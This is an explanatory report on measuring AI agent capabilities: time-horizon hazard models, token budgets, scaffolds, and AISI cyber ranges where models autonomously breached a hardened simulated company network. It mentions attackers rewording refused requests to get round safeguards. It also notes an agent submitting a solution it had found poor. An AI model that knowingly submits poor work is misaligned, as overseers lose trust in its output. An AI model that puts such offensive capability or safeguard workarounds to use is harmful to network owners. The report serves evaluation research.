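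Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that this problem affects any curve of the kind METR fits. If β is 1 or less, a mixture of tasks with constant hazards can produce exactly the same curve. More generally, suppose each task has a Weibull hazard with the same k, and some tasks are harder than others by a constant factor. A logistic curve with slope β is then compatible with any k of β or more. Hamilton's estimates have the same limitation, since a Weibull curve with an overall k of 0.6 is compatible with any k of 0.6 or more on the individual tasks.

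For Opus 4.6, with a β of about 0.6, the hazard could be falling (k between 0.6 and 1), constant, or rising. Measuring the curve more precisely wouldn't show which, because all three produce exactly the same curve. Zhao simulated tasks with a constant hazard and varied difficulty, fitted a Weibull curve as Hamilton had done, and got a k of 0.53.

The curve can sometimes rule out a declining hazard, because k can't be smaller than β. If β is above 1 and the other assumptions hold, the hazard must rise at least some of the time. In METR's formula, β is above 1 when the 80% horizon is more than a quarter of the 50% horizon.

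The same problem weakens the comparison with people. The human curve averages over people of different ability as well as tasks of different difficulty, so a k of 0.37 doesn't show that people recover from mistakes better than agents do.

### What repeated runs add

Running an agent several times on the same task gives information about difficulty that the curve lacks. If an agent passes 50% of runs because it passes every task half the time, two runs on the same task will both succeed 25% of the time. If it always passes half the tasks and never passes the others, both runs will succeed 50% of the time.

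Zhao showed how to use this to estimate the change in hazard. Under a constant hazard, two separate runs of a one-hour task both succeed as often as one run of an equally hard two-hour task, since both require two hours without failure. This holds for every task, so it also holds for any mixture of easy and hard tasks, as long as the mixture is the same at every length.

If the hazard falls during a task, the second hour of a two-hour task is safer than another first hour. Two one-hour runs then succeed together only as often as one run of a task longer than two hours. If the hazard rises, the matching task is shorter than two hours. In Zhao's model, the relation is

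P(two runs at length t both succeed) = P(one run at length 2^(1/k) × t succeeds)

An evaluator can plot how often a single run succeeds and how often two runs both succeed at each task length, then measure the distance between the two curves. If the rate for pairs at each length equals the single-run rate at twice that length, the hazard is constant.

In METR's data, which include many repeated runs, Nguyen and Fithian found that all of a model's runs on a task had the same result in 83% of cases. If the runs were independent and succeeded at the rates on the fitted curve, the figure would be about 60%. Much of the variation in results is therefore between tasks, as it was for GPT-5.

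Zhao applied the method to two public releases of METR's data. The older release has 170 tasks and the newer one 228, with 155 in both. None of Zhao's main analyses gave a 95% interval containing only values that imply a declining hazard. This removes the main support for a decline, but it doesn't prove that the hazard isn't declining.

Some results suggest that the hazard rises during a task for the strongest models. Zhao compared runs launched at different times, because runs launched together can share a fault, such as a slow server. In the older release, the entire interval for each of the five strongest models (o4-mini, o3, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max) indicated a rising hazard. The rate at which both runs in a pair succeeded on one-hour tasks matched the success rate of single runs on tasks of about 71 to 81 minutes. If the hazard were constant, it would have matched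 the rate on two-hour tasks.

The newer release gives weaker support for a rising hazard. With all pairs of runs, nine of the ten strongest models had intervals on that side. Only five had enough runs launched at different times, and three of those five had such intervals. When Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed with people, none of the ten did, whereas three of the five models in the older release still did.

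Errors in the estimated times might have produced the result on the full set, or the two groups of tasks might differ in some other way. Having fewer tasks also widens the intervals, so the zero doesn't show that the hazard is constant. But task lengths are most trustworthy where the times were measured, so a conclusion that disappears on those tasks isn't secure.

The method also needs several assumptions that METR's data can't confirm:

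- Separate runs of a task are independent once its difficulty is fixed. Any shared fault would make the hazard appear to rise.
- The mixture of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length.
- METR's decisions about which tasks to rerun, and which failed runs to exclude, don't depend on the results.
- The logistic curve correctly describes how success falls with length.
- A one-hour task is like the first hour of a longer task.

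If the last assumption is wrong, the results for the strongest models have another explanation. Long tasks might contain harder problems from the start, so that difficulty grows faster than human time while the hazard within each task stays constant. For example, a two-hour programming task may involve a subtler bug than a one-hour task, as well as more typing.

Evaluators could distinguish between these explanations by cutting the same task to several lengths and running each version many times. They could also insert errors partway through, as Sinha and colleagues did, to see whether later failures become more common. METR's existing data don't allow the length comparison because each task appears at only one length.

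### From 50% to 99%

The uncertainty about hazards matters most to people who need an agent to succeed almost every time. The table shows three curves for an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, extended to other success rates. The logistic curve uses the β of 0.6 from the Opus 4.6 example, and the Weibull curve uses a k of 0.49 so that its 50% and 80% horizons match the logistic curve's. The constant-hazard curve has no second parameter to adjust, so its 80% horizon is different.

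| Success rate | Constant hazard | Logistic | Weibull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40 hours | 467 hours | 139 hours |
| 50% | 12 hours | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| 80% | 3.9 hours | 71 minutes | 71 minutes |
| 90% | 1.8 hours | 18 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 99% | 10 minutes | 20 seconds | 8 seconds |
| 99.9% | 1 minute | 0.4 seconds | 0.07 seconds |

The logistic and Weibull curves agree closely at success rates between 50% and 90%, where METR has most of its evidence, but their 99.9% horizons differ by a factor of six. Ord reports a larger gap from Hamilton's fits, where the Weibull 99% horizon is a twentieth of the logistic one, and concludes that nobody knows which to believe. Hamilton found that the two curves fit METR's data about equally well, so the data don't show which is right.

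The figures in the bottom row don't mean much, because an agent that occasionally fails trivial tasks for reasons unrelated to their length, such as misreading an instruction, may have no 99.9% horizon at all. One of the curves Barry tried never rises above 99.5%, a limit loosely based on how often people fail trivial tasks.

The top row matters for attacks because an attacker who can retry unnoticed may be satisfied with a 10% success rate. Across the three curves, the task length at that rate ranges from one working week to nearly twelve. An institute could underestimate this risk by a factor of ten if it relies on a constant hazard, or overestimate it by as much if it relies on the logistic curve. No task in Time Horizon 1.1 is long enough to test either prediction.

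METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at about the same pace as the 50% horizon, because the 50% and 80% trends have been similar. Even if METR is right, the time the 99% horizon would take to reach the present 50% horizon depends on how success falls with task length. Under a constant hazard, it would need about six doublings, or 22 months at one doubling every 3.6 months. Under the logistic curve in the table, it would need 11 doublings, or about 40 months.

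METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. Kwa estimates that measuring them would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, with fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% were faulty, even a perfect agent would score 98%, and its 99% horizon would be measured as zero.

A company that wants an agent for a particular job can avoid much of the extrapolation by testing the agent on that job. It would still need many runs, because showing a success rate of at least 99% with 95% confidence takes 299 successes in a row.

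## How token budgets and scaffolds change the result

An agent's success rate, and any time horizon fitted to it, depends on the token budget (how much text the evaluators let the model process) and on the scaffold they run it in. A larger token budget can make a model's measured time horizon several times longer. Changing the scaffold usually moves the score by a few points, but sometimes by much more.

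### Why a budget cuts off the longest tasks first

Agents use tokens quickly because the model rereads the history of the run each time it chooses an action. Suppose each command and its output add 2,000 tokens to the history. The model reads 2,000 tokens the first time, 4,000 the second time and so on, so after n commands it has processed

2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + n) = 1,000 × n(n + 1)

tokens. A budget of 2.5 million, which AISI uses for its time horizons, would stop this agent after 49 commands. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, found that this reading, and not the text the model writes, accounts for most of the cost of coding agents.

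Longer tasks take more commands and so need more tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* compares how long a task takes people with the fewest tokens any agent used to solve it, across 78 of AISI's own cyber tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks. Token use grew in proportion to human time raised to a power of roughly 0.7 to 1.0, so a task that takes people twice as long needs about 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens.

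A token budget can produce a measured time horizon even for an agent that has no such limit. For example, an agent might be able to do any task but need a million tokens for each hour the task would take a human. With a budget of five million tokens, it would pass every task up to five hours long and fail every longer one, so evaluators would report a horizon of about five hours.

AISI thinks The Last Ones would take an expert about 20 hours. No model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens. If AISI had stopped every run at 10 million tokens, the newer checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview would have finished the task in none of its ten runs, instead of six.

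The relationship between task length and token use is too loose to predict the budget for a particular task. AISI's rule of thumb is that a minute's work takes thousands of tokens, an hour's work millions and a week's work billions. Those jumps are too large if token use rises with task length to a power of 1.0 or less, because a 40-hour task would then need at most 40 times as many tokens as a one-hour task. Scaling up from the 30 million tokens for The Last Ones gives only 50 to 60 million for a working week. The mismatch may arise because AISI fitted its curve to the successful run that used the fewest tokens on each task, and typical runs use more.

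Bai and colleagues found a much weaker link when they ran eight models on 500 software problems. Experts' estimates of how long each problem would take correlated only modestly with token use (rank correlation 0.32). About 7% of the problems rated under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average problem rated over an hour. But only three of the 500 problems were rated above four hours, and a link is harder to see over such a narrow range. In mathematics, *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) also found powers mostly below 1 when comparing token use with the fastest human solvers' times.

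Across four runs of the same problem, the most expensive typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and Bai and colleagues report differences of up to 30 times. A budget close to what a task normally needs will stop some runs and let others finish, which can make the agent look unreliable.

### What larger budgets revealed

AISI and Irregular tested larger budgets on their private cyber tasks, using models released before and during November 2025. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per run, and Irregular 1,000 turns. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Newer models gained more from the extra budget than older ones.

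Each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million. That is a little over five points per doubling, so the next five points would take about 100 million tokens. Individual runs with the 50-million limit were fairly cheap, at about $10 on average and less than $60 at most, but testing gets expensive because evaluators need many tasks and several runs of each.

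McFadyen and colleagues then checked whether the effect extends beyond cybersecurity. They ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks, with one simple scaffold and ten runs per task. In half of the runs, the scaffold gave the model feedback on whether each submitted answer was correct, while in the rest it only acknowledged receiving the answer. The table shows the average gain from extending the usual budget.

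| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Extended budget | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
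| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems and varied widely between models. The TerminalBench figure depends on what counts as the usual budget. That benchmark limits time, not tokens, and McFadyen and colleagues estimate that its limits correspond to between 0.9 and 7.3 million tokens. They measured the gain from the top of that range, while AISI's article uses a starting point nearer the bottom and describes performance as still improving at ten times the usual budget.

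On HealthBench, every model stopped improving within the usual budget. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or trying an exploit, and help little when it gets no such feedback. This would explain why cyber tasks benefit so much.

Evaluators can also look at why the failed runs ended. In the runs with feedback, 39% of TerminalBench failures had used up their tokens, compared with about 1% on SWE-Bench Pro. Almost all the failed SWE-Bench Pro runs ended because the model kept submitting the same answer. A failure with most of the token budget unused is much better evidence that the agent couldn't do the task, at least with that scaffold, than a failure where the tokens ran out.

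### How the budget changes time horizons and trends

Time horizons change a lot with the token budget. When AISI raised the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the 80% horizon of the most capable models rose from about 2 hours to about 14 hours. One recent model went from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours.

The number of tokens a task needs grows at most in proportion to the time it takes a human, so if tokens were the only limit, 20 times the budget should have allowed tasks at least 20 times as long. The horizon grew only sevenfold, so the agents must also have failed for other reasons.

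The 14-hour figure is less certain than the direction of the change. As of May, AISI's longest task took 12 hours, and AISI couldn't calculate horizons without the 2.5-million-token cap. AISI has since used a penalised fit, which can give a finite horizon even when a model passes nearly every task. But that estimate depends partly on the penalty, and 14 hours is probably longer than the longest task.

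The token budget also affects how fast AI seems to be improving. For models released over the previous year, AISI's fitted trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, because the low cap held back the newest models most. For example, a 60% steeper trend would shorten a doubling time of 4.7 months to 2.9 months. The 60% figure is based on few models and includes the longest time horizons, which are uncertain, so it could easily change.

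A horizon measured under a low token cap describes what models can do with few tokens, so readers need to know the budget. *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, an article in The Decoder, reports that Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, found a 50% horizon of about three hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex on cyber tasks with two million tokens. METR's 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 comes from mostly different tasks and a different budget, so the gap between the two figures doesn't show how much worse the model is at hacking.

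### Ways the budget effect can be overstated

AISI estimated horizons at lower budgets by counting any run that hadn't succeeded within the lower budget as a failure. This saves a lot of computing, but an agent told it has 50 million tokens may work more slowly than one told it has 2.5 million. In that case, the method understates what the agent could do on a small budget and overstates the benefit of a large one. In a July note on measures of ability, METR (2026) recommends telling agents their budget and how they will be scored, but says it is unclear how much this matters in practice.

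McFadyen and colleagues gave each run credit for its best submission, even if the agent later replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. In runs where the model got no feedback on whether its answers were right, counting only the first or last answer lowered scores on most benchmarks, most of all on HealthBench. A user who doesn't know which answer is right therefore wouldn't get the full benefit. Feedback also helped. On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger budget added 15.5 points with it and 8.3 without it. Such feedback is realistic for an attacker who can see whether an exploit worked, but much less so for someone seeking medical advice.

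Bai and colleagues found that the runs that used the most tokens on a problem succeeded no more often than runs that used a moderate number. Agents tend to use the most tokens when they are stuck, and the runs with the highest use contained many repeated views and edits of the same files. This finding is compatible with AISI's results, because raising the limit can still help runs that were making progress when they reached it.

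### One long run or many short ones

Evaluators can use 100 million tokens for one long run or for ten runs of 10 million each. No model has finished The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens, so ten short runs would probably not produce a completion.

Averages over many tasks hide this threshold. In *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues looked at tasks one by one and found that successful runs of the same task needed fairly similar numbers of tokens on a logarithmic scale. The success rate on each task therefore rises over a narrow range of budgets. Different tasks have different thresholds, so the average climbs smoothly.

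McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten short ones that shared the same total budget, counting the ten as a success if any of them succeeded. At the largest budgets, the ten short runs did better on all five benchmarks, but the difference varied:

| Benchmark | One long run | Ten short runs |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50% | 78% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 42% | 61% |
| TerminalBench | 66% | 72% |
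| FrontierMath | 63% | 65% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67% | 70% |

HealthBench scores therefore do rise with extra computing, if it is used for fresh attempts and someone can pick out the best one. On the last three benchmarks, ten short runs did better than one long run only when the total budget was close to the maximum, because each short run needed enough tokens to make progress. Newer models also gained less from splitting the budget. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short runs than with one long run.

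The best choice may lie in between. Liu, Mang and colleagues (*When Agents Slow Down*, 2026) gave four commercial coding agents up to 100 million tokens on 14 open-ended problems, such as packing shapes tightly or speeding up code. These problems have no final answer, so an agent can keep improving its score. Liu and colleagues combined the different kinds of score using Elo ratings, which turn chess players' wins and losses into a number.

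They compared the agents with simply starting again and keeping the best attempt. If one person makes n independent attempts and another makes m, each attempt is equally likely to be the best of all, so the first person wins with odds of n to m. On the Elo scale, this is a lead of

400 × log₁₀(n/m)

points, so ten times as many attempts always add 400 points. Several of the agents at first improved faster than this within a single session. By the largest budgets, all of them were improving more slowly in the pooled results, so fresh starts would have been a better use of the remaining tokens.

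On one packing problem, an agent running Kimi K2.7 fell below that rate after about 38 million tokens. Liu and colleagues predicted that three sessions would be the best way to divide a budget of 100 million tokens, and three was the best of the six divisions they tried. It beat one long session by 264 Elo points and ten short ones by 355, which correspond to winning about 82% and 89% of comparisons. The best number of sessions will differ between tasks, so a test that uses only one long run can understate what an agent could do with the same number of tokens.

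The right length of run also depends on whether the aim is to save money or to find the limit of what an agent can do. Irregular proposes measuring the cost per success, which is the total cost of all runs divided by the number that succeed. With invented figures, it might look like this:

| Budget per run | Average cost | Success rate | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million tokens | $4 | 5% | $80 |
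| 30 million tokens | $9 | 30% | $30 |
| 100 million tokens | $20 | 40% | $50 |

On their hard tasks, AISI and Irregular found that the cost per success fell and then rose as the token budget grew, and was lowest at the middle budget. Evaluators who stopped there would miss the tasks that agents can complete only with the largest budget.

### What different parts of a scaffold do

A scaffold affects how many commands an agent can run within a token budget. Many long runs need context compaction, in which the scaffold replaces older parts of the history with a summary. McFadyen and colleagues' scaffold compacted the history whenever it passed 130,000 tokens. In the earlier example, where each command adds 2,000 tokens, an agent without compaction would use up 50 million tokens after 223 commands, if its model could read a history that long. With compaction at 130,000 tokens and short summaries,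 it could run more than 700 commands. But a summary can leave out information the agent needs later, such as a password.

*Beyond Compaction* (2026) tested a method that removes selected parts of the agent's history. Keeping about 50,000 tokens cost up to three times less than keeping more than 120,000, with no measurable loss of accuracy. But the agent took up to twice as long because it had to re-examine code.

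Giving an agent more tools doesn't necessarily help. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), which uses "harness" to mean scaffold, cites a case from the software company Vercel in which cutting an agent's tools from 15 to two raised its success rate from 80% to 100%. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of scaffolds, also concludes that complexity doesn't predict success and that a few well-designed tools can do nearly as well as a large framework.

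Planning aids and extra agents have mixed effects as well. In February, METR (2026) compared its own scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe, with two commercial coding products, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. ReAct is a simple loop in which the model acts and reads the result. In Triframe, one copy of the model advises, others propose actions, and others rate the proposals before the scaffold carries out the best one. Claude Code can start helper agents and prompts the model to keep a to-do list. Codex is a simple loop with more elaborate instructions and a better tool for editing files.

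METR compared the time horizons of Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct and Claude Code, and of GPT-5 in Triframe and Codex, and found no statistically significant difference for either model. To see how much the results depended on chance, it resampled them at random many times. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of these samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. The Claude Code runs had eight million tokens each, and repeating them with 32 million barely changed the horizon.

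The transcripts suggest why the commercial products didn't do better. Claude Opus 4.5 once followed its four-step plan, found that the solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes offered to help more, although no user was present. Companies design these products for people who check in on the work, so the products may do better in normal use than in METR's unattended tests. METR's preliminary results also show that Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct and GPT-5 did better in Triframe, so having several copies of a model work together doesn't help every model.

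### How much the scaffold changes the score

Several larger experiments on coding also found that scaffolds had small effects on success. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three models in three scaffolds on 642 tasks. The choice of scaffold explained 0.3% of the variation in success, compared with 2.7% for the model and 32% for the task. One model, Inkling, did 5.8 to 7.5 points worse in one scaffold than in the other two. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) compared a minimal scaffold with three richer ones on 58 chains of coding requests. None of the richer scaffolds raised the success rate of any of the four models, and five of the 12 differences were clearly negative.

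The scaffold affected token use more than success rates. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one scaffold and 2.6 million in another. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* found that tokens per solved task differed by up to 40 times, although success rates for the same model differed by no more than eight points. Under a tight token budget, a scaffold that uses more tokens would have more runs cut off, which would lower its score.

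In other comparisons, scaffolds changed success rates much more. In *PolyWorkBench* (2026), which tests long office-style workflows in several languages, Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded 92% of the time in Claude Code and 70% in Codex, but GLM-5.1's results differed by less than one point across the scaffolds. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* reports that on a small set of software problems, Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate fell from 68% in a coding scaffold to 34% in a general-purpose one, and GPT-5's fell from 46% to 12%.

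These results probably differ because some experiments compare several scaffolds that suit the task, while others include one that doesn't. A model may also do better with tools from its own developer, as Opus 4.8 did. Newer models might be less sensitive to the choice of scaffold. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* lists scores from 34% to 54% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in different scaffolds, and a narrower range of 73% to 78% for Opus 4 and 4.5. But the Opus range combines two models and covers fewer scaffolds, and the drop for Sonnet 4.5 shows that a recent model can still do badly in an unsuitable scaffold.

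Small samples can also make scaffolds look more different than they are. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) ran three models in four scaffolds on 15 customer-service tasks and found a gap of 26.7 points, or four tasks, between GPT-4o's best and worst scaffolds. If all four scaffolds had a true success rate of 50% and their results were independent, the best and worst would differ by about 27 points on average. Using the same tasks for each scaffold reduces the role of chance somewhat, but 15 tasks are still too few to show that a gap this large is real. The finding that ReAct came last for all three models is a little more convincing.

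Scaffolds can also change which model looks best. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how closely model rankings matched across scaffolds, with higher values meaning a closer match. The result was 0.85 on a test of reproducing scientific results but only 0.15 on a web-browsing test, though the second figure is very uncertain, with an interval from almost zero to 0.58. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a larger study by Ndzomga, covering 33 scaffolds and eight benchmarks, in which rankings stayed stable even though scores became harder to predict. Rankings therefore seem to carry over between scaffolds better than scores do, but not on every task.

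Few of these experiments involved hacking, and none used a cyber range. AISI says its simple scaffold understates what models can do. Irregular's *Model Evaluation*, a report on GPT-5.2-Codex, likewise says other scaffolds might be needed to find the model's upper limit on long attack scenarios. The coding results suggest that switching to another standard scaffold would add little on average, but they don't show how much a skilled attacker could gain by adapting a scaffold to a particular network.

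### What determined users and typical users would get

A determined user can keep adjusting the scaffold until it works well. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* describes one case in which automatic improvement of a scaffold raised GPT-5.4's score on TerminalBench from 69.7% to 77.0%. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* reports that developers' published scores tend to be 2 to 4 points higher than scores from the best open scaffolds. An evaluator who spends a week on prompts and tools may therefore miss some of the performance that a well-funded group could get from the same model in a year.

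Reporting the best of many attempts creates the opposite error. If evaluators test four equally good scaffolds on 15 tasks each and report only the highest score, an agent with a true success rate of 50% will score about 63% on average. They can avoid this by choosing the scaffold on one set of tasks and measuring its success rate on another. Even a real success after dozens of 100-million-token runs is weak evidence of what an ordinary user would get from one short run.

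A high token bill doesn't by itself make a result unrealistic, because larger tasks also cost more when people do them. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* recommends separating the higher cost of larger tasks from a rise in AI spending relative to the human cost of the same task. At AISI's prices, the most expensive 50-million-token run cost less than $60, much less than several hours of an expert's time. Evaluators should still include the cost of failed runs, because users pay for those too.

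### What a report should state

Readers often can't tell which of these errors affects a published score. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 sources that reported results on the benchmarks they used, including developers' reports and leaderboards. Of these, 69% gave no token budget, 93% gave no cost limit and 56% didn't say how many runs each task had. To make a score interpretable, evaluators should state:

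- the token budget, any limits on time or commands, and whether the agent knew about them
- the average cost of a run, including failed runs, and the cost per success
- the scaffold and its version, including its tools, how it shortens the history and how much effort went into adapting it
- the number of runs, how the evaluators chose among several answers, and whether the agent learned which answers were correct
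- the share of failed runs that reached a limit, and whether the success rate was still rising at the largest budget

McFadyen and colleagues measure the rise at the end of the curve by comparing the score at the full budget with the score at half of it:

slope = (score at full budget − score at half budget) / log₁₀(2)

The slope is the number of percentage points a score gains per tenfold increase in tokens, and anything below one point is treated as nearly flat. If an agent scores 40% at 25 million tokens and 43% at 50 million, the slope is about 10 points. The score is still rising, so 43% is a lower bound on what the agent can do. By this measure, three of the five models examined on The Last Ones were still improving at 100 million tokens. The other two had levelled off, Mythos Preview at a high average number of steps and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at a low one.

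The measure needs many runs. With ten runs on a single range, one late success raises the completion rate by 10 points and the slope by 33. A flat curve from ten runs isn't conclusive either, because an agent that succeeds late in one run out of 20 would usually have no late successes in ten.

Testing every model at the largest budget would be expensive, so AISI is trying to define a "minimum informative budget", beyond which extra tokens don't reveal more tasks that a model can solve. It also hopes to predict the results of large-budget runs from smaller ones. Jorgensen and colleagues could tell successive generations of models apart using 20 runs cut off at one million tokens, whereas the full test used five runs on each of 107 tasks with a budget of 50 million. But they found it hard to predict which new tasks a new model would solve, so evaluators still need the long runs to test for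 a dangerous capability that no earlier model has shown.

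## From a test environment to a defended network or a real job

A cyber range is a network that evaluators built, so even a run with a generous token budget and a good scaffold may not show how an agent would perform against a company's real network. Real networks differ in ways that mostly make attacks harder, though some make them easier. Tests of ordinary work have a similar problem, because a grading program may pass work that a client would send back.

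### How ranges differ from real networks

The table lists the main differences between a range and a real network, and how each affects an agent's success rate on the range. The last column describes Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range.

| Difference | Effect on the success rate | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Planted weaknesses | Usually raises it | No planted route |
| Initial access | Raises it | No login details, but a router error opened up internal systems |
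| No defenders | Raises it | Automated protection, but no people |
| No penalty for noise | Raises it | Nobody investigated suspicious activity |
| Small size | Could raise or lower it | Small, with no cloud systems or real users |
| Narrow objective | Could raise or lower it | One administrator account |

On a test range with a planted route to the objective, an agent that runs out of ideas has good reason to keep looking, whereas an attacker on a real network may be searching for a way in that doesn't exist.

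But real networks also accumulate weaknesses by accident, and a small, newly built range has few of them. Suppose one machine in a hundred has a forgotten flaw that an agent could use. A network of 20 machines, about the size of The Last Ones, has an 18% chance of containing at least one such machine, while a network of 500 has a 99% chance. Finding a flawed machine among 500 takes longer and creates more activity that defenders could detect, so a larger network isn't necessarily easier to attack.

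A test that starts the agent inside the network skips a stage at which attacks can fail. If an intruder gets onto an employee's computer in one attempt out of five, the payroll agent's 30% completion rate becomes 6% for the whole attack. But a determined group can send deceptive emails to every employee or buy stolen login details, so its overall rate may stay close to 30%.

When a test doesn't penalise noisy behaviour, an agent can freely try thousands of passwords. A real system might lock the account or alert someone, so such runs overstate how well the same behaviour would work on a monitored network. They are also a poor guide to how the agent would do if it tried to stay hidden, because it had no reason to.

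A test with a narrow objective can also overstate or understate the risk. An intruder who controls an administrator's account hasn't yet stolen or damaged anything, and still has to find something valuable and get it out. But a criminal gang rarely needs one particular account, and may settle for the payroll database if it can't get into the research servers.

### A hardened network with no planted route

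Zero Energy removes the first of these differences and reduces some of the others. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), AISI's technical report, describes the range as a test of whether models can, on their own, find and exploit a route through a company network that nobody has planted. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the range took five months to design, build and secure. SpecterOps helped to build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber defence agency, reviewed the design.

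The simulated company does sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the company's network has three separate account systems, one each for the corporate, management and research sections. The network's protections include a dedicated workstation for administrators' most sensitive work, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and security software on the machines.

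Each agent started on its own computer, which could reach the network but had no login details for it. AISI gave the agents only an objective, which was to take control of the Windows systems in the research section by recovering the stored form of the password for that section's main administrator. Because there were no predefined steps, the score couldn't depend on how the designers divided the attack, but it also doesn't show how far a failed run got.

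| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median tokens | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | 73.1 million | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | – | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – | – |

An unrelated infrastructure fault ended a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. The five hours in the headlines refers to GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes, about a third of its median time. Thesis9 also objects to comparing those five hours with the five months people spent on the range, because the people were building the network, not attacking it. AISI can't say precisely how much harder Zero Energy is than The Last Ones.

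Besides applying known techniques, the agents formed hypotheses about how the hardened services worked, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen agents do this on its earlier ranges.

The result depended on a large token budget. At least half of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs used about 73 million tokens or more, so they would have failed under the limit of 50 million that AISI used in some earlier experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are also inconclusive. AISI notes that it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

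The change from no successes to only successes may also exaggerate how much the models' skills improved. When a task has one all-or-nothing objective, an agent that lacks a single necessary skill will fail every run, and a successor that has it may pass every run. Results from many separate tasks show the size of the improvement better. In tests by Irregular, the average success rate on long attack scenarios rose from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% for GPT-6 Astra. That is a large gain, but Sol was already a capable model.

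### What twelve successes establish

If p is the agent's success rate, the chance that all 12 runs succeed is p^12. The exact (Clopper–Pearson) 95% interval leaves 2.5% for error at each end, so its lower bound is the value of p at which twelve successes would happen only 2.5% of the time:

p^12 = 0.025, which gives p = 0.025^(1/12) ≈ 0.74

GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on Zero Energy could therefore be as low as about 74%. The 78% given earlier for the same result is a one-sided bound, which puts the whole 5% at the lower end. For GPT-6 Astra's 11 completed runs, the bound is 72%. Counting the interrupted run as a failure would lower it to 62%, a modest difference.

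These bounds apply to further runs by the same model with the same setup on the same network. They don't cover other companies' hardened networks, or even other networks that AISI might build to the same standard. Repeated runs gave the agent more chances to make mistakes, but the machines, the protections and AISI's errors in setting them up stayed the same.

For a claim about networks in general, the sample size is one. If AISI had picked Zero Energy at random from a large set of hardened networks, and the agent could reliably solve it, the same calculation would give a lower bound of 0.025^(1/1), or 2.5%, on the share of those networks that the agent could solve. To raise that bound to 74%, the agent would have to solve all of twelve randomly chosen networks. Repeating the attack on one network can't establish that the agent could solve most of them, though it may well be able to.

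### How the set-up helped and hindered the agents

AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off. According to Thesis9, OpenAI told The Guardian that AISI had tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra and that the public version has tighter safeguards. OpenAI reports that when it tested attempts to get around the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

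A 91.5% refusal rate could reduce successful attacks by more or less than 91.5%. The reduction could be smaller because someone who is refused can reword the request or try another account. It could be larger because a long attack may need many separate requests to get through. Safeguards limit who can use the model's abilities, so switching the safeguards off was the right way to measure those abilities.

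The most serious limitation is probably that no person or AI system responded to alerts, so the test can't establish whether an agent would avoid detection or keep its access once defenders started looking for it.

Speed would matter much more with defenders present. Suppose, for illustration, that a security team had a 5% chance each hour of noticing the intruder and cutting off its access. An attack lasting 15.4 hours would go unnoticed 45% of the time, and one lasting 42.6 hours only 11% of the time. The two Astra models had the same success rate on Zero Energy, but the faster one could be about four times as likely to finish on a network monitored this closely. In practice, the chance of detection also depends on what the agent does, and an agent trying to stay hidden might work more slowly.

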